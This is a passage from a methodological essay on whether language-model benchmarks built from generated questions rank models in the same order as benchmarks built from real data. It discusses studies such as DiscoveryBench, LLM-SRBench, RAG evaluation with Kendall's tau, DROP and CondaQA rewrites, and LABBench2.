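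Real data made mechanistic questions easier, which Shi and colleagues attribute to standard variable names. A model that recognises the quantities in a table can recall how they are related instead of working it out from the numbers. Real data also made exploratory questions harder, which the researchers attribute to noisy variables and inconsistent table layouts. Both explanations are plausible, but they were not tested separately. Replacing the column names in SDA-Real with neutral labels would measure the effect of familiar names.

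Keeping the question types in order is also a weaker result than keeping the models in order, and three models are too few to test whether the model order holds. The fine-tuned Llama's score is a reason to doubt that it does. Training on other SDA-Synth questions raised that score from 5% to 55%, within about three points of GPT-5.4. The researchers split the benchmark by question, not by dataset, so the model had probably trained on questions about the same 50 datasets. Someone choosing a model by its SDA-Synth score could easily overrate the fine-tuned Llama.

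### When real data are easier

An earlier benchmark, *DiscoveryBench* (2024), showed a similar advantage for real data. Its developers built 264 tasks from published papers by repeating the original analyses, which took up to 90 person-hours per dataset and often failed. They also had language models generate 903 tasks, with noise and missing values added to the data. They describe models' scores on the two sets as similar, but scores were higher on the real tasks in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and method.

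With a method that alternates between reasoning and running code, the models also ranked in opposite orders on real and generated tasks. On real tasks, GPT-4 scored 15.6 out of 100, GPT-4o 15.4 and Llama 3 13.5. On generated tasks, Llama 3 scored 12.0, GPT-4o 11.6 and GPT-4 7.4. The differences on real tasks are small enough that they could be due to chance, but GPT-4's drop is large enough that "similar" does not describe it well.

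Part of the advantage may have come from prior knowledge. Llama 3 scored 11.5 on the real tasks when it had only the question and a description of the dataset, and 12.1 when it wrote code to analyse the data. These models are now old, and *Agentics 2.0* (2026) cites 33.7 as the best result in a later comparison. But the problem persists in newer benchmarks. *DSGym* (2026) reports that agents answered a substantial share of the questions in three prominent data-analysis benchmarks without access to the data files.

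*Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the same effect by asking eight models to predict how well four algorithms would perform on various datasets. For LiNGAM, which has many published results, the models' coverage (a measure of how often their predictions held) was 23.2% lower on newly generated datasets than on well-known ones. For NOTEARS, which is newer and has fewer published results, coverage was 1.7% higher on the generated datasets. If generated datasets were simply harder, coverage should have fallen for both.

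In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from benefiting from familiar equations when finding the formula behind a table of numbers, a task called equation discovery. They rearranged well-known physics equations to solve for a different variable in 111 problems, and combined known terms with invented ones in the other 128. For instance, a reaction rate might include the ordinary term −kA² and the unusual term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. The best systems found 31.5% of the rearranged equations and 28.1% of the equations with invented terms.

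Software computed all the numbers in both sets from the equations, so the similar scores don't show how models would perform on real measurements. The score on rearranged equations is also low partly because Shojaee and colleagues discarded any that a language model could guess without the numbers.

In spectroscopy, a model could score higher on measured data than on simulated data because it recognises the compounds, even if their real spectra are harder to read. A fair comparison needs compounds that are equally unfamiliar in both versions.

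### Questions answered from documents

Many companies use language models to answer questions about their own documents. A retriever finds relevant passages, and the language model, called the generator, writes an answer from them. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested whether these systems rank in the same order on generated questions as on human-written ones. They used two public question sets and two from a software company, with about 100 human-written questions from each. GPT-4o wrote another 100 questions and answers for each set from the same kinds of documents.

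The systems scored lower on the human questions throughout. GPT-4o's questions were mostly more specific and could usually be answered from one passage, while real users' questions often needed several.

To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's τ. It counts the pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D):

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

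τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four systems form six pairs, so two rankings that disagree about one pair have a τ of (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

In the first experiment, the generator stayed the same and the retriever had four settings: at most one passage, at most five, at most ten, or always ten, even if they matched the question poorly. The average τ over the four question sets depended on how the researchers scored the answers.

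| Measure | What it compares | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Wording of the answer and the reference, with a penalty for surplus words | 0.84 |
| ROUGE | Wording, with a penalty for missing words | 0.67 |
| Semantic similarity | Meaning of the answer and the reference | 0.67 |
| Context precision | Whether the retriever ranked useful passages first | 0.08 |

The first three values are encouraging but easy to overrate. Two random rankings of four systems will agree on at least five of the six pairs one time in six. Also, more passages usually gave better answers, so almost any reasonable set of questions would have put the settings in roughly the right order. Context precision failed because the single best passage usually contained the answer to a generated question, so the generated questions did not penalise the one-passage setting, which did badly on most of the human questions.

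In the second experiment, the researchers kept the retriever fixed and compared five language models as generators. Agreement was much worse. Some combinations of question set and measure still gave a moderate or high τ, but several gave values near or below zero. Van Elburg and colleagues plot these values without averaging them. They suspect that the narrower questions suited some models' style of answering, and that GPT-4o, one of the five generators, may have had an advantage on questions it had written. A benchmark of generated questions may therefore be good enough for adjusting one system but not for choosing between models.

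### How a ranking can survive a change in the average

A ranking survives if all scores fall by the same amount, and it can also survive unequal drops if the gaps between the models are wide enough. For two models, A and B,

gap on real questions = gap on generated questions − (A's drop − B's drop)

The order changes only if A leads on the generated questions and its drop exceeds B's by more than that lead. In this invented example, the average falls by 25 points in both cases.

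| Model | Generated | Real, equal drops | Real, unequal drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 55 | 45 |
| B | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 35 |
| Average | 70 | 45 | 45 |

With equal drops, the ranking survives. With unequal ones, B overtakes A.

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities, and CondaQA, which requires reasoning about negation. They then tested five models on both the human-written and generated versions.

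| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |

The five models' average score was 21 points higher on the generated version of DROP than on the human version, but their order did not change. On CondaQA, the average rose by only 7 points, but GPT-4o went from last place to first and τ was −0.2. The size of the shift therefore does not reliably predict whether the ranking holds. The best and worst models were 24 points apart on the human version of DROP, compared with 11 on CondaQA, so the order on DROP was harder to change. Some of the change in order on CondaQA could also be due to chance.

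Generated questions may stay closer to real ones if developers make small changes to real material. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) asked 22 models to find places where a paper's code does not match the paper. They collected 92 real discrepancies from GitHub reports and published attempts to reproduce results, and had GPT-5 create 543 more by altering the code of other papers. But the real cases come mostly from computer science, while almost half of the generated ones come from other fields, such as physics and statistics. In 78% of the generated cases and 55% of the real ones, the code does something different from what the paper describes, rather than one of them leaving something out. A gap between a model's scores on the two sets could therefore be due to the subject or the type of discrepancy.

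However, GPT-5 changed only a small part of each project and left the paper and the rest of the code as people had written them, so most of the difficulty of reading a long, untidy project remained. The best models found only 46.7% of the real discrepancies. This may overestimate how many they would find in practice, because language models helped to check the real cases and could have rejected some that they failed to understand.

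A similar approach in spectroscopy would start from a measured peak list and change one thing, for example by merging two signals or adding a solvent peak. The question would keep its real shifts, and the developer would still know exactly what had changed.

The gap in scores between generated and real questions varies widely. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), models writing whole classes of code had success rates of 84–88% on a synthetic benchmark and 25–34% on real projects. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) reports equivalent results for 282 generated and 27 natural cases in which retrieved documents contradict each other. But with so few natural cases, the comparison could miss a large difference, and its equivalence margin was ±20 percentage points.

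### What goes wrong when a language model writes the questions

A language model that writes questions freely makes different mistakes from a program that computes answers from a formula. The model has usually seen the source text, so its questions can include terms that a person would learn only from the answer. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, measured this in 77,004 search queries written by eight models. One task described someone worried about the symptoms of mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. People searched for the disease by its common name, while a model used the term "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob".

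Such terms made up 7.4% of the specific concepts in the queries and appeared in 97 of the 100 topics. Human checkers confirmed about 68% of the flagged cases under a lenient standard, so the true rate may be nearer 5%. The models used these terms even when given only the task description, so their general knowledge was enough to cause the problem. Telling them to avoid unsupported terms reduced the problem but did not end it. Generating many queries and keeping only those that passed a check removed 99% of the terms that the check could detect. A comparable mistake in a chemistry question would be to call an unknown ester "the ester".

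Models also tend to do well on tests they have written. *Silencer* (2025) reports an average advantage of 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), models wrote and graded translation tests, and every model ranked itself first. Each wrote in a narrow style that suited it, and more varied source texts only partly reduced the bias. But GPT-4 Turbo gained only 3 points on the new CondaQA questions, which it had written, while GPT-4o gained 14.

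Many generated questions break the rules of the test. In the study by Gill and colleagues, early prompts produced valid questions only 25% of the time for DROP and 37.5% for CondaQA. The researchers then had the model write eight questions for each passage and kept the first that passed a series of filters, each of them another request to a language model. One filter rejected questions that needed outside knowledge. Validity rose to 88.7% for DROP and 72.8% for CondaQA. The last DROP prompt had produced only valid questions in a trial of 16, so a trial that small can miss a fault that affects one question in nine.

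A valid question can still have a wrong answer key. Gill and colleagues did not rely on the model for the answers, and kept only questions on which at least two of three people agreed. Computing the answers with a program, as in SDA-Synth, avoids most wrong keys but not all ambiguity. Shi and colleagues still had to remove 86 multiple-choice questions that had a second correct option or an option too close to the right answer.

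Limited variety is harder to filter out because it is a property of the whole set. In the retrieval study, the human questions and answers varied greatly in length from one source to another, while the generated ones were much alike. Generated questions are not consistently longer or shorter than human ones. For CondaQA, people wrote longer questions than the model did, but *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that real search queries were shorter than generated ones. A developer therefore cannot fix the problem by asking the model for longer or shorter questions.

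### Making generated questions harder

Asking a language model for difficult questions may not work either, because models are poor judges of difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of reading and writing questions with students' results. All the models had trouble recognising the hard questions, and GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were.

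Opinions about quality do not reveal the problem. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two language model judges preferred generated mathematics and physics problems to expert-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Human judges can make the same mistake. The researchers recruited by Gill and colleagues often preferred the generated material because it followed the instructions more closely, although it was easier for most models.

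Testing models is a more reliable way to measure difficulty. In *Data Swarms*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several question-writing models and repeatedly adjusted them towards versions whose questions lowered the best test-taker's score. On school mathematics problems, the best test-taker scored 91.5% on human questions and 95.0% on questions from a standard generation method, but only 71.4% on those from the adjusted models. Generated questions therefore need not be easy. However, this method can favour questions with wrong answer keys, as can keeping only the questions that models fail.

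### Supplementary files in biology

Like MolQuest, some biology benchmarks take questions from papers' supplementary files. LAB-Bench introduced a set of these, called SuppQA, in 2024. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with 125 new questions without answer options. Biologists who had or were pursuing doctorates wrote the questions, and other experts reviewed them over several rounds. The writers had to ensure that only the supplementary file contained the answer and that no other source contradicted it.

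Web search and the ability to run code improved models' scores on these questions, but the scores stayed well below those for finding information in the main text of papers. Laurent and colleagues suspect this is largely because supplementary files mix PDFs, spreadsheets, data tables and figures. MolQuest's questions avoid this difficulty because its pipeline has already found the right passage and turned it into a tidy record. Both benchmarks use authentic data from supplementary files, but only the biology questions test whether a model can find and open those files.

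Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on the corresponding parts of LAB-Bench. The older benchmark also used real papers, so synthetic data cannot explain the drop. Most of the new questions have no answer options, and many require the model to find a source itself. One part of LABBench2 comes close to a paired test of how having to find the source affects accuracy. It presents each figure as an image, inside the full paper, or not at all, in which case the model has to find the paper. Accuracy fell at each step, although the data stayed the same.

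Generated questions can also test whether models can retrieve data. Biologists wrote 20 templates and expanded each into 20 versions, making 400 questions about DNA and protein sequences. Models did nearly as well when the sequence was in a file as when it was in the prompt, but very poorly when they had to retrieve it from a database.
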